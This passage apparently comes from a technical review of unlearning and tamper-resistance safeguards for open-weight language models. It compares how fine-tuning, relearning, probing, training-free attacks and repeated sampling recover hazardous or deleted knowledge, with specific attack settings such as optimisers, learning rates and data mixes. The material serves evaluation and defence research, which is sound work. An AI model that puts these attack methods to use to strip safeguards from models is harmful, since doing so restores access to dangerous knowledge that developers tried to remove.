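The effect also lasted beyond the 64 simulated steps. In one real attack, entropy stayed near its maximum of 11.76 nats for about 200 steps, and the attacker's loss remained above 7 nats for all 1,000. At 7 nats, the correct token has a typical probability of about one in 1,100. A model that had never been trained on material about biological weapons would have a lower loss, because its training on other English would still let it predict much of the text correctly. The high loss therefore suggests that TAR obstructs training, whether or not it also removes knowledge.

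### Hazardous knowledge before and after fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge as a proxy for the dangerous details. Random guessing would give a score of 25%. They ran 26 fine-tuning attacks on the biology model and 24 on each of the others, varying the data, optimiser, learning rate and other settings. Most attacks used 500 steps or the equivalent. They measured general ability by the score on unrelated subjects in MMLU, a broad exam.

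| Method | Biology: general ability / hazardous before / after (%) | Chemistry: general ability / hazardous before / after (%) | Cybersecurity: general ability / hazardous before / after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 / 70.5 / 70.5 | 68.2 / 47.8 / 47.8 | 68.2 / 46.4 / 46.4 |
| Maximum entropy only | 65.0 / 33.2 / 65.8 | 67.5 / 50.0 / 45.7 | 66.5 / 28.7 / 41.7 |
| Simulated attacks, capped cross-entropy | 49.1 / 31.2 / 50.6 | 47.8 / 29.9 / 33.6 | 36.0 / 26.6 / 35.1 |
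| TAR | 54.7 / 28.1 / 35.2 | 56.5 / 28.4 / 27.1 | 60.7 / 23.6 / 28.6 |

The second row is a rare test of an ordinary entropy loss on knowledge from pretraining, using a method much like ME+GD. On biology, the method lowered the score to 33.2%, but fine-tuning restored 90% of the original model's lead over guessing. On chemistry, the method didn't lower the score.

TAR did far better after the attacks, and both of its stages contributed. On biology, a model trained with Random Mapping alone scored 27.3% before fine-tuning and 61.6% after. A model trained with the simulated attacks alone scored 47.3% before and 35.5% after, so the simulated attacks provided the resistance to fine-tuning but left much of the knowledge accessible at release.

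The protection depends on which attacks TAR simulates. When one type of attack was added to its training, the biology score after similar real attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. Developers can patch weaknesses this way only if they anticipate them.

TAR lowered general ability by 10.6 points on average. Giving the entropy term a quarter of the weight reduced the drop for biology from 12.6 points to 4.8, but raised the score after attacks from 35.2% to 39.9%. Tamirisa and colleagues also report that when hazardous scores stayed low after fine-tuning, general ability fell too. Leaving the attacker with a broken model counts as a successful defence, but that model's low score is poor evidence about what information it contained. Users with harmless aims could also end up with a broken model if their data contained some of the restricted material.

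SOPHON did not transfer well to language models. Tamirisa and colleagues' adaptation left Llama with a general score of 27.2% on the biology task, close to guessing. But they adapted the loss that uses true labels, so the uniform-target version remains untested on language models.

### Repeating the attacks

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran three of the original attacks on the released biology model, using the original code and five random seeds per attack. The original paper had reported that two of the attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45%. In the reruns, the best result for every attack exceeded 60%, close to the score before TAR. The best result matters more than the average because an attacker needs only one successful run.

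They traced much of the protection to instability at the start of fine-tuning, when very large gradients apparently damage the model. Attacks that avoided this instability consistently recovered most of the score. One common type of fine-tuning also largely broke the safeguard. The original paper had already found this, but the reported average included only two attacks of that type.

Fine-tuning on the retain set, which should contain none of the removed knowledge, also largely restored the score. The retain set includes general biology, which might help a little with the questions, but the score rose from near guessing to near its original level, which is hard to explain unless the knowledge was still in the weights.

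In their revised paper, Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that results vary at 1,000 steps. A bug had made their test attacks present the data in the same orders as the simulated attacks. After fixing it, they still found consistent resistance for 500 steps. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, while Qi and colleagues quote the original claim as 5,000 steps.

TAR also damaged general ability more than MMLU scores had shown. Qi and colleagues found that the latest biology model's accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8% on school mathematics problems and from 54.7% to 21.1% on a programming test. The model often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions about biology. It also complied with more harmful requests of other kinds, perhaps because TAR's training had weakened its earlier training to refuse.

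Later studies have found similar problems in other defences. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends Qi and colleagues' tests from two defences to six and concludes that protection erodes as fine-tuning continues, which matters because the attacker decides how long to train. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) retests RepNoise, which pushes harmful representations toward random noise, much like TAR's first stage. After one attack, RepNoise's harmfulness score was 15.7, 44.4 or 36.9, depending on the random seed.

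Some attacks need no training. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used such attacks on safeguarded models, including TAR, and raised the success rate of harmful requests from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete standard because users can manipulate prompts or activations much more easily. These results don't contradict the claims of TAR's developers, who excluded prompt attacks from their threat model, but an actual attacker would use the easiest method.

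### Filtering the knowledge out before pretraining

A developer can instead keep the knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and others after removing documents about biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document with at least two terms from a list of keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to keep harmless documents that the keyword filter would have dropped in the last phase of training. The two-stage filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

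These models are the closest thing to a large language model that never had the knowledge. They aren't an exact match, because a keyword filter misses some documents and a model can infer some hazardous facts from ordinary biology.

The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text over 10,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. They left out TAR because earlier studies had found it fragile and damaging to other abilities, so there is no direct test of filtering against TAR. At their batch size, 10,000 steps cover about five times as many passages as a 500-step attack on TAR.

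They also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. A fine-tuned model could therefore reach TAR's 35.2%, or even 45%, without any hazardous knowledge, though this shortcut alone doesn't account for scores above 60%. To limit such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the model without showing it the choices.

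Filtering can't help a model that already exists, and it doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone supplies. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding a safeguard after pretraining reduced this ability, but no model resisted fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 fine-tuning steps cost only about $200. It also notes that nobody has rigorously studied how tamper resistance changes with model size.

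### Slow recovery and missing information

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can contain no information about an answer and still learn it in one step. Suppose the input X is +1 or −1, the right answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX. At a = 0 the output is always zero, so it has no mutual information with the answer. The squared error is (a − 1)²/2, whose gradient at zero is −1. A single gradient step of size 1 therefore gives a = 1 and perfect answers, because the input already contains everything the model needs.

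Relearning can also be slow when no information has been removed. If we set the readout weights to zero in the toy model with one hidden coordinate h, and shrink h to a hundredth of its size, a probe can still read the sign of h perfectly. But when only the readout weights train, their gradients are 100 times smaller, and each change in a weight also moves the output 100 times less. At a fixed learning rate, learning therefore takes about 10,000 times as many steps.

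Rosati and colleagues found signs of such obstruction in a small language model. After unlearning, the model took an average of 252 steps to relearn a task, while a control never trained on the task took 75 to learn it. Rewriting one unlearned model's weights without changing the function they computed cut its recovery from 280 steps to 25. The information in the model was the same, so the number of steps could not have measured it.

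Rosati and colleagues also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models with a short attack that trained on some WMDP questions. The filtered model reached 58.5% on those questions and the unfiltered one 68.9%, but a similar rewriting raised the filtered model's score to 69.3%. Another rewriting made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance. That seems too strong, because on questions left out of the attack the rewritten filtered model scored 54.0%, below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The experiment had only three runs of 293 steps, so it can't show how much of the filtered model's advantage during 10,000 steps of training was real.

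Fine-tuning on unrelated text is a better test of erasure, since it can't teach the missing facts. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on Wikipedia articles, hazardous knowledge didn't increase, while the safeguards added after pretraining quickly failed. TAR's score on hazardous knowledge rose only from 28.1% to 30.1% after gentle fine-tuning on economics, but it recovered most of its original value when Qi and colleagues trained on the retain set. The retain-set result is strong evidence that TAR had not erased the knowledge, and the economics result shows that some fine-tuning leaves it hidden.

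## Testing unlearned language models by probing, relearning and repeated sampling

The fine-tuning attacks on TAR recovered hazardous knowledge from a model that had scored close to guessing. Other researchers have run similar tests on models that had unlearned news articles, scientific abstracts or TOFU's invented authors. They trained probes on the hidden layers, varied the relearning attack, and sampled many answers to the same question. Most of these models had unlearned by gradient ascent, NPO or RMU, which pushes the model's activations on the forget set toward a random vector. Only *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested losses closely related to maximum entropy, so any conclusion about entropy methods from the other studies is an inference.

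### A direction that the readout ignores

Reisizadeh and colleagues aim to prove that a language model's last hidden layer can still contain information that its output doesn't reveal. Let C be the text so far, R the representation that the model computes from it, and S the sensitive content, such as an author's birthplace. The readout turns R into logits WR + b, and the model samples the next token Z from their softmax. Moving R a distance t along a direction v adds tWv to the logits. If all entries of Wv are equal, every logit changes by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. The theorem allows each entry of Wv to differ from a common value by up to ε.

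Measured from its overall mean, the activation along v is μ_S + ζ, where μ_S is its average for content S and ζ is the remaining variation. The theorem assumes that ζ is normally distributed with variance τ², and that both ζ and the part of R perpendicular to v are independent of C and S. Then

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²),

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S).

The entropy power N(μ_S) measures how widely μ_S is spread and equals the variance for a normal distribution. With a variance of 1, τ² = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the representation contains at least 2.3 nats of information about the sensitive content, while the second bound is only 0.0001 nats.

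The assumptions don't fit an ordinary language model, which computes R from C without randomness. C and S together therefore determine ζ, so ζ can't be independent of them unless it is constant. The second bound has a related problem. C fixes the distribution of Z, so I(S; Z | C) is zero for every such model, even one that outputs the secret. The unconditional I(S; Z) measures how much a user learns about S from the output.

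The conclusion still holds, because the toy model with one hidden coordinate and zero readout weights proves it without noise. Neither argument shows that training produces such a readout. A real model may also encode the same fact in many directions, and the readout would need zero weight on all of them.

### Probes that write answers

Earlier tests of RMU used a linear probe that chose among multiple-choice answers. Reisizadeh and colleagues argue that a model can fail such a test just because unlearning disturbed the ranking of a few options. They instead use a generative probe, a new readout matrix that generates free text from the activations at one layer. They initialize the matrix as a copy of the unlearned model's readout, train it for up to 50 epochs with the rest of the network frozen, and then score its answers to the held-out fifth of the forget-set questions.

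After Llama-3.2 1B had unlearned 20 TOFU authors with NPO, SimNPO or RMU, probes usually recovered more true answers from its hidden layers than it gave in its output. On MUSE News, the unlearned models' outputs had almost no verbatim overlap with the deleted articles, but probes recovered some of the wording at several layers. WMDP's biology questions were asked without their answer options, and a language model judged the free-text answers. Gradient ascent with a retain loss, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero at the output, but probes recovered substantial content. RMU had looked best on the multiple-choice version, with 31.2% accuracy against 42.5% for NPO, but it leaked far more to the generative probe.

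These experiments have no retrained control, although TOFU and MUSE both provide one. Even a clean model's continuations of the deleted news articles have a word overlap of about 0.20 with the originals, because news reports resemble each other. A probe that repairs output broken by unlearning could therefore reach 0.20 without any memory of the articles. One of the paper's examples, which asks when Paul O'Grady hosted Elton John's stag party, has a similar problem. Models unlearned with three different methods gave wrong years, while probes on all three gave the right one, 2005. But John's civil partnership in December 2005 was international news, so a model that had never read the deleted article might also know the year.

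The split between training and test questions may also help the probe. Unless the split keeps each TOFU author's 20 questions together, the probe trains on about 16 of them and answers the other four. The readout of Llama-3.2 1B has about 260 million weights, enough to learn a good deal about 20 people. This effect can be large, as when an image probe recognised a class in a network retrained without that class. The probing results are good evidence that hidden layers can be informative even when the output is suppressed, but they don't measure how much of that information came from the forget set.

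A recovery test that tries only one repair can make information seem to be gone when it is not. In a version of Samanta and colleagues' small autoencoders with an extra layer, restoring the saved output bias barely raised the suppressed feature's detection score, from 0.509 to 0.538, where 0.5 is guessing. Restoring the output weights as well raised it to 0.688.

It is a mistake to count any increase in output as recovery. Replacing the clipped output with its absolute value increased the output, but the detection score fell to 0.159 because the network responded more strongly when the feature was absent. The equivalent check for a language model is whether an attack also makes the model give the "recovered" answer to other questions.

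They also found that training only the outputs other than the feature's own could weaken the feature. A lower probe score after ME+GD could therefore come from training on the retain set. Comparing it with the score of a model trained on the retain loss alone would show how much of the drop is due to the entropy term.

### Training against the probes

Reisizadeh and colleagues also propose a remedy, PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). It trains readout probes at four layers to predict the forget set as well as possible, and trains the model to minimise

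L_forget + α L_retain − (β/4) Σ_ℓ L_probe(ℓ),

where L_probe(ℓ) is the prediction error of the probe at layer ℓ. The forgetting loss is NPO. PARS took about two hours longer to train than NPO alone and used 15% to 50% more GPU memory.

The last term lowers the likelihood of the true text, as Elazar and Goldberg's gradient reversal does, but it doesn't push the probe's prediction toward uniform. A maximum-entropy version would replace L_probe with the entropy of the probe's predictions, much as Patil and colleagues did with GPT-J's own readout at intermediate layers. Either version can succeed by making the hidden state uninformative or by exploiting weaknesses in the probes used in training.

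The table shows scores before and after a 75-step relearning attack. SAM is a version of NPO designed to resist such attacks by training the model so that what it forgot stays forgotten when its weights change slightly.

| Method | TOFU, true answers given: before / after (%) | MUSE News, verbatim memory: before / after | MUSE News, forgotten knowledge: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.7 / – | 56.3 / – | 63.7 / – |
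| NPO | 18.6 / 20.4 | 0.3 / 41.5 | 41.3 / 50.1 |
| SimNPO | 15.6 / 22.4 | 13.9 / 78.9 | 47.1 / 52.7 |
| SAM | not tested | 0.0 / 41.3 | 42.3 / 50.1 |
| PARS | 13.0 / 20.4 | 0.9 / 26.8 | 40.1 / 45.3 |

PARS clearly helped on News. After relearning, its verbatim score was 35% lower than SAM's and its knowledge score was 10% lower. The paper's text reports larger reductions, 61% and 19%, which don't match its results table. The text also claims perfect forgetting on TOFU, but the table shows that the model still gave 13.0% of the true answers. After relearning, PARS did no better than plain NPO on TOFU.

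The forgotten TOFU answers also scored −104.6 on a membership test with PARS, compared with −1.8 for the original model and between −3.1 and −6.3 for the other methods. The paper treats lower scores as better, but a score this far from every other model's could instead reveal that these texts were deleted, as BLADE's did. Only a comparison with a retrained model's score could show which interpretation is right.

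The finished model should be tested with a stronger probe than those used in training. The new probes were the same kind of readout matrix as the training probes, and the paper reports no probe that has multiple layers of its own or combines several of the model's layers. The stag-party example, where the probe failed to find the year after PARS, comes from layer 28, one of the four layers PARS had trained against. Elazar and Goldberg found that even a fresh adversary of the same design could recover information that the training adversary missed. The relearning results suggest that PARS left recoverable knowledge, though without a control they can't show how much.

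### Relearning after many deletion requests

Xu and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove arXiv abstracts and GitHub code from the language model Yi-6B in 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then tried to restore it. Rounding the weights to four bits recovered nothing, five examples from the forget set in the prompt gave 0.01%, and rewording the input or adding a jailbreak prompt gave 0.03%. Fine-tuning on the forget set restored 78.2%.

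Prompts probably failed because the model was broken. In a similar run with a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set also fell, from 65.5% to 6.2%. A model that can't predict ordinary text won't output a secret however the attacker words the question, so its failure to do so isn't evidence about what information it still contains.

Fine-tuning without the deleted texts also restored accuracy on the forget set, reaching 75.9% with an equal amount of retained data and 65.7% with unrelated general text. The model can't learn the deleted abstracts from such data. But a competent language model can predict much of any abstract or program, so part of this recovery must be general ability coming back. The experiments lack a clean control that would show how much.

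Xu and colleagues call forgetting "reversible" if fine-tuning almost restores performance on the forget set, and "catastrophic" if unlearning also ruins performance on the retain set. In their experiments, the learning rate used for unlearning largely determined which kind occurred. The table includes random-label training and PDU, which both have a uniform target.

| Method and learning rate | Forget set: unlearned / relearned (%) | Retain set: unlearned / relearned (%) |
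|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, 0.000005 | 9.1 / 80.0 | 6.2 / 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, 0.00003 | 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 1.8 |
| Random labels, 0.000005 | 0.1 / 80.8 | 0.4 / 65.3 |
| Random labels, 0.00003 | 0.0 / 4.3 | 0.0 / 2.8 |
| PDU, 0.000005 | 14.7 / 72.1 | 35.8 / 60.4 |
| PDU, 0.00003 | 1.6 / 41.2 | 4.8 / 54.9 |

The random-label result at the lower rate is the most direct evidence about a uniform target. Unlearning raised perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between, from 3.8 to 57,035 on the forget set and from 7.8 to 53,377 on the retain set. Yi has a vocabulary of 64,000 tokens, so a uniform prediction would have a perplexity of 64,000. The method had no retain loss, and it left the model almost maximally uncertain on both sets. Fine-tuning on the forget set then brought perplexity back to 3.6 and 7.7, slightly lower than before unlearning.

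The run at the higher rate serves as an accidental control. Fine-tuning those weights on the same data reached only 4.3% accuracy, so the data alone could not have taught the other model to predict the text with 80.8% accuracy. Most of what that model needed was still in its weights, even though its output was almost uniform. The comparison can't separate memorization of the deleted texts from general knowledge of English and code, both of which the output had hidden.

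Unlearning can be irreversible in this sense without erasing the targeted information. Gradient ascent and random labels at the higher learning rate destroyed the model's ability to predict any text, and a short fine-tuning run couldn't restore it. PDU's lasting damage at that rate fell mainly on the material it was meant to remove. After relearning, its accuracy was 10.6 points below the original model's on the retain set and 37.7 points below on the forget set. RMU showed almost the same pattern, with drops of 8.7 and 33.4 points, which suggests that the high learning rate mattered more than PDU's uniform target.

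Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting and selective forgetting with WAGLE, which changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. After 50 requests, forget-set accuracy was 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. In a second run, fine-tuning on retained data raised it from 37.8% to 46.9%. They call this forgetting "seemingly" irreversible. The hedge is justified because neither attack used the forget set, and in their main experiments a tenth of that set was enough to restore most of the accuracy.

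Mean PCA distance is meant to predict recovery without running an attack. It measures how far the average activations move along the two main directions in which the original model's activations vary. For gradient ascent on Yi-6B, it was about 12 when forgetting was reversible and 133 when it wasn't. No single threshold works across models, since Qwen3-14B recovered from a distance of 40 while Llama-3-8B-Instruct failed to recover from 34. Even within that Llama model, a larger distance didn't always mean less recovery. Gradient ascent moved the activations by 2.6 and fine-tuning restored 77.2% accuracy, whereas NPO moved them by 1.3 and fine-tuning restored only 43.6%.

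### How the attack's settings change the verdict

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, varied the relearning attack itself. They used Llama-3.2 1B with 20 of TOFU's authors removed, and included the retrained model in every comparison. No method they tested uses an entropy loss. Their score, extraction strength, is

1 − k/|y|,

where |y| is the length of the true answer and k is the smallest number of its opening tokens that someone must supply before the model completes the rest exactly. A score of 0.4 means that the model can finish the last 40% of the answer by itself. The attacks in this table trained on the forget and retain sets together.

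| Attack | Retrained | RMU | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 |
| Learning rate 0.000005, one epoch | 0.062 | 0.047 | 0.104 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, one epoch | 0.068 | 0.461 | 0.137 |
| Learning rate 0.00002, one epoch | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 |
| Learning rate 0.0001, one epoch | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 |
| Learning rate 0.00001, ten epochs | 0.365 | 0.999 | 0.820 |

At the lowest learning rate, RMU looks more thoroughly unlearned than the retrained model, but doubling the rate makes it by far the worst of the three. At the highest rate, the attack damages every model's general performance and the differences between them almost disappear.

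The optimiser can have as large an effect. At a learning rate of 0.0001, plain stochastic gradient descent left RMU at its starting value of 0.035, while Adagrad, which adapts the step size for each weight, raised it to 0.597. A developer who tested only stochastic gradient descent would report that RMU completely resists relearning.

The result also depends on the attack data. One epoch on the forget set or the retain set alone left this RMU model at 0.038 and 0.039 respectively, but one epoch on both raised it to 0.461. Extra training steps can't fully explain the increase. The combined set has ten times as many examples as the forget set, but the retain set alone is nearly as large. The result also varies between models, as another RMU model in the same paper reached 0.420 after training on the forget set alone.

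Chen and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why attacks that use only retained data are weak. The gradient on a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. If an input to a layer is active on forgotten texts but inactive on retained ones, training on retained texts can't change the weights that multiply it. Forgetting that depends on those weights remains after the attack, though training on forgotten texts can still undo it.

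Their method, based on this idea, sets such weights to zero. After one epoch, the pruned model had recovered less than models unlearned with RMU or NPO, with a score of 0.120, but it reached 0.752 after ten epochs. Pruning also lowered the model's utility from about 0.59 to 0.41.

Ten epochs also raised the retrained model's score from 0.060 to 0.365, although it had never seen the 20 authors before the attack. NPO's 0.820 therefore includes some new learning. The 0.455 gap between the two scores doesn't measure old knowledge exactly, because the models may learn at different speeds, but new learning is unlikely to explain a gap that large. After one gentle epoch on the forget set alone, the retrained model's score rose only from 0.060 to 0.071. This makes it more likely that BLADE's large loss of forgetting after one epoch came mostly from recovering old knowledge, although BLADE's attack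 used twice the learning rate.

A model can also look resistant to attack because it lost almost no knowledge in the first place. Chen and colleagues added random noise to Qwen2.5-14B, moving its weights nearly as far as their pruning method did. Its score on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%, and further training on retained data didn't raise it, because there was almost nothing to recover. On a test that measures only the change after an attack, the noise would score as well as a real defence.

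### Facts that don't give each other away

Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the removed facts can teach it those facts again, so correct answers afterward don't show that it had kept them. Deeb and Roger's test reduces this problem by fine-tuning the model on one group of removed facts and testing it on a second group that the first doesn't help it guess.

Suppose a model answered 80% of four-option questions correctly before unlearning and 25%, the guessing rate, afterwards. An attacker then fine-tunes it on 80 of the 100 removed facts. This can teach the model those 80 answers and restore both its ability to output stored facts and its tendency to answer, but it gives the model no information about the other 20. If accuracy on those 20 rises to 70%, the model must have kept most of them. The recovered share of the original accuracy is 70/80, or 88%, the lowest figure Deeb and Roger found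 for facts from pretraining. A model that had lost the facts would stay at 25%, a recovered share of 31%.

The test can prove that information survived, but a low score doesn't prove that it is gone, because fine-tuning on the first group might fail to recover the second. It is also hard to make the two groups independent. TOFU's questions aren't independent when the same author appears in both groups, and Feng and colleagues found that even different TOFU authors share enough regularities to help a model that had never seen the benchmark.

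None of the other studies in this section fully meets the requirement. Chen and colleagues trained on the same answers they then tested. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on unrelated text, which couldn't reveal the deleted abstracts, but their score also rose with general language ability. A multiple-choice question about a specific fact would better separate knowledge of the deleted text from general language ability.

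Deeb and Roger did not test an entropy loss. The nearest evidence is from Tamirisa and colleagues, whose entropy-only model regained most of its hazardous biology knowledge after fine-tuning, but their attacks usually trained on related text. ME+GD's removal of knowledge about 20 real people from Llama-3 would suit the independent-facts test well. An attacker could fine-tune the model on questions about ten of the people and then ask about the other ten. The model would probably recover much of what it knew about them, because ME+GD's loss, like the losses Deeb and Roger tested, doesn't require the model to discard a fact that no longer affects its predictions.

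### Asking the same question 128 times

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most likely token. Real products usually sample, so the same question can get different answers. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measured what an attacker could learn by asking repeatedly. If S_1, …, S_k score how much each of k sampled answers reveals, from 0 to 1, then

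leak@k = E[max(S_1, …, S_k)].

If each of k sampled answers independently reveals a fact with probability p, the probability that at least one reveals it is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fact that appears in 1% of answers has a 72% chance of appearing at least once in 128 answers.

Taking the maximum of a single batch of k answers gives a noisy estimate. Instead, they generate n = 200 answers per question. If c of them reveal the fact, the estimate is

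1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of all possible batches that contain no leak. If two of the 200 answers leak, the estimate for k = 64 is 54%.

The results below are for TOFU with 20 authors removed from Llama-3.2 1B. Another language model judged whether each answer implied the true one.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
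|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| NPO+ENT | 0.246 | 0.514 | 0.764 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.041 |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to forget. The second row weakens that conclusion, because the retrained model also answers 62% of the questions correctly at least once in 128 attempts. In one MUSE question, a Polish bus route numbered 666 gets a new number, and the retrained model's 64 attempts included the correct 669. With enough attempts, a retrained model will often guess an author's genre or a bus number. NPO's score of 0.745 at 128 attempts is 0.12 higher than the retrained model's, which suggests that some knowledge remained, but much less than the 0.745 alone would suggest.

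The paper's own method, RULE, samples answers from the model during training, adds the revealing ones to the forget set and unlearns again. Its score of 0.041 is far below the clean model's. RULE therefore protects very well against repeated questions, but the model must be avoiding true answers that a model without the information would sometimes give by chance.

The leak depends heavily on a sampling setting called top-p, which limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. On TOFU, sampling more answers hardly increased leakage when top-p was 0.2, even at a high temperature, which makes sampling more random. When top-p was 1, sampling more answers clearly increased leakage, even at a low temperature. A company could set a low top-p on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can change that setting.

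NPO+ENT adds a penalty on entropy to NPO, so training makes the predictions more certain, which is the opposite of what a maximum-entropy method does. The reasoning is that if the most likely answer is harmless, a more certain model will rarely sample anything else. In this comparison, NPO+ENT leaked more than NPO at every number of sampled answers. Lowering entropy also gives no protection when the most likely answer is the true one.

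A maximum-entropy loss should protect against repeated sampling because it spreads probability across the vocabulary. If a model's prediction is uniform over 128,000 tokens, even a one-token answer has only a 0.1% chance of appearing in 128 attempts. Reisizadeh and colleagues didn't test such a method, but they found that an NPO model that answered WMDP's biology questions with gibberish leaked nothing under repeated sampling.

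Partial flattening offers less protection. Reisizadeh and colleagues show that once a model samples the first token of a forgotten fact, it often completes the rest with high confidence. If the first token keeps a probability of 5% and the rest always follows, 64 attempts have a 96% chance of revealing the fact. BLADE's entropy threshold permits a probability that high, although its average probability was much lower. If PALU's 5,000 leading candidates for the first token do become equally likely, the right one has a probability of at most 1/5,000, and 128 attempts would have at most about a 2.5% chance of finding it.

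Of these tests, entropy methods are most likely to pass repeated sampling, because it depends only on the model's output distribution, which they flatten. Before fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues' random-label model made predictions close to uniform over Yi's whole vocabulary, so it would almost certainly have passed. Fine-tuning then brought its accuracy on the deleted texts back to 80.8%.
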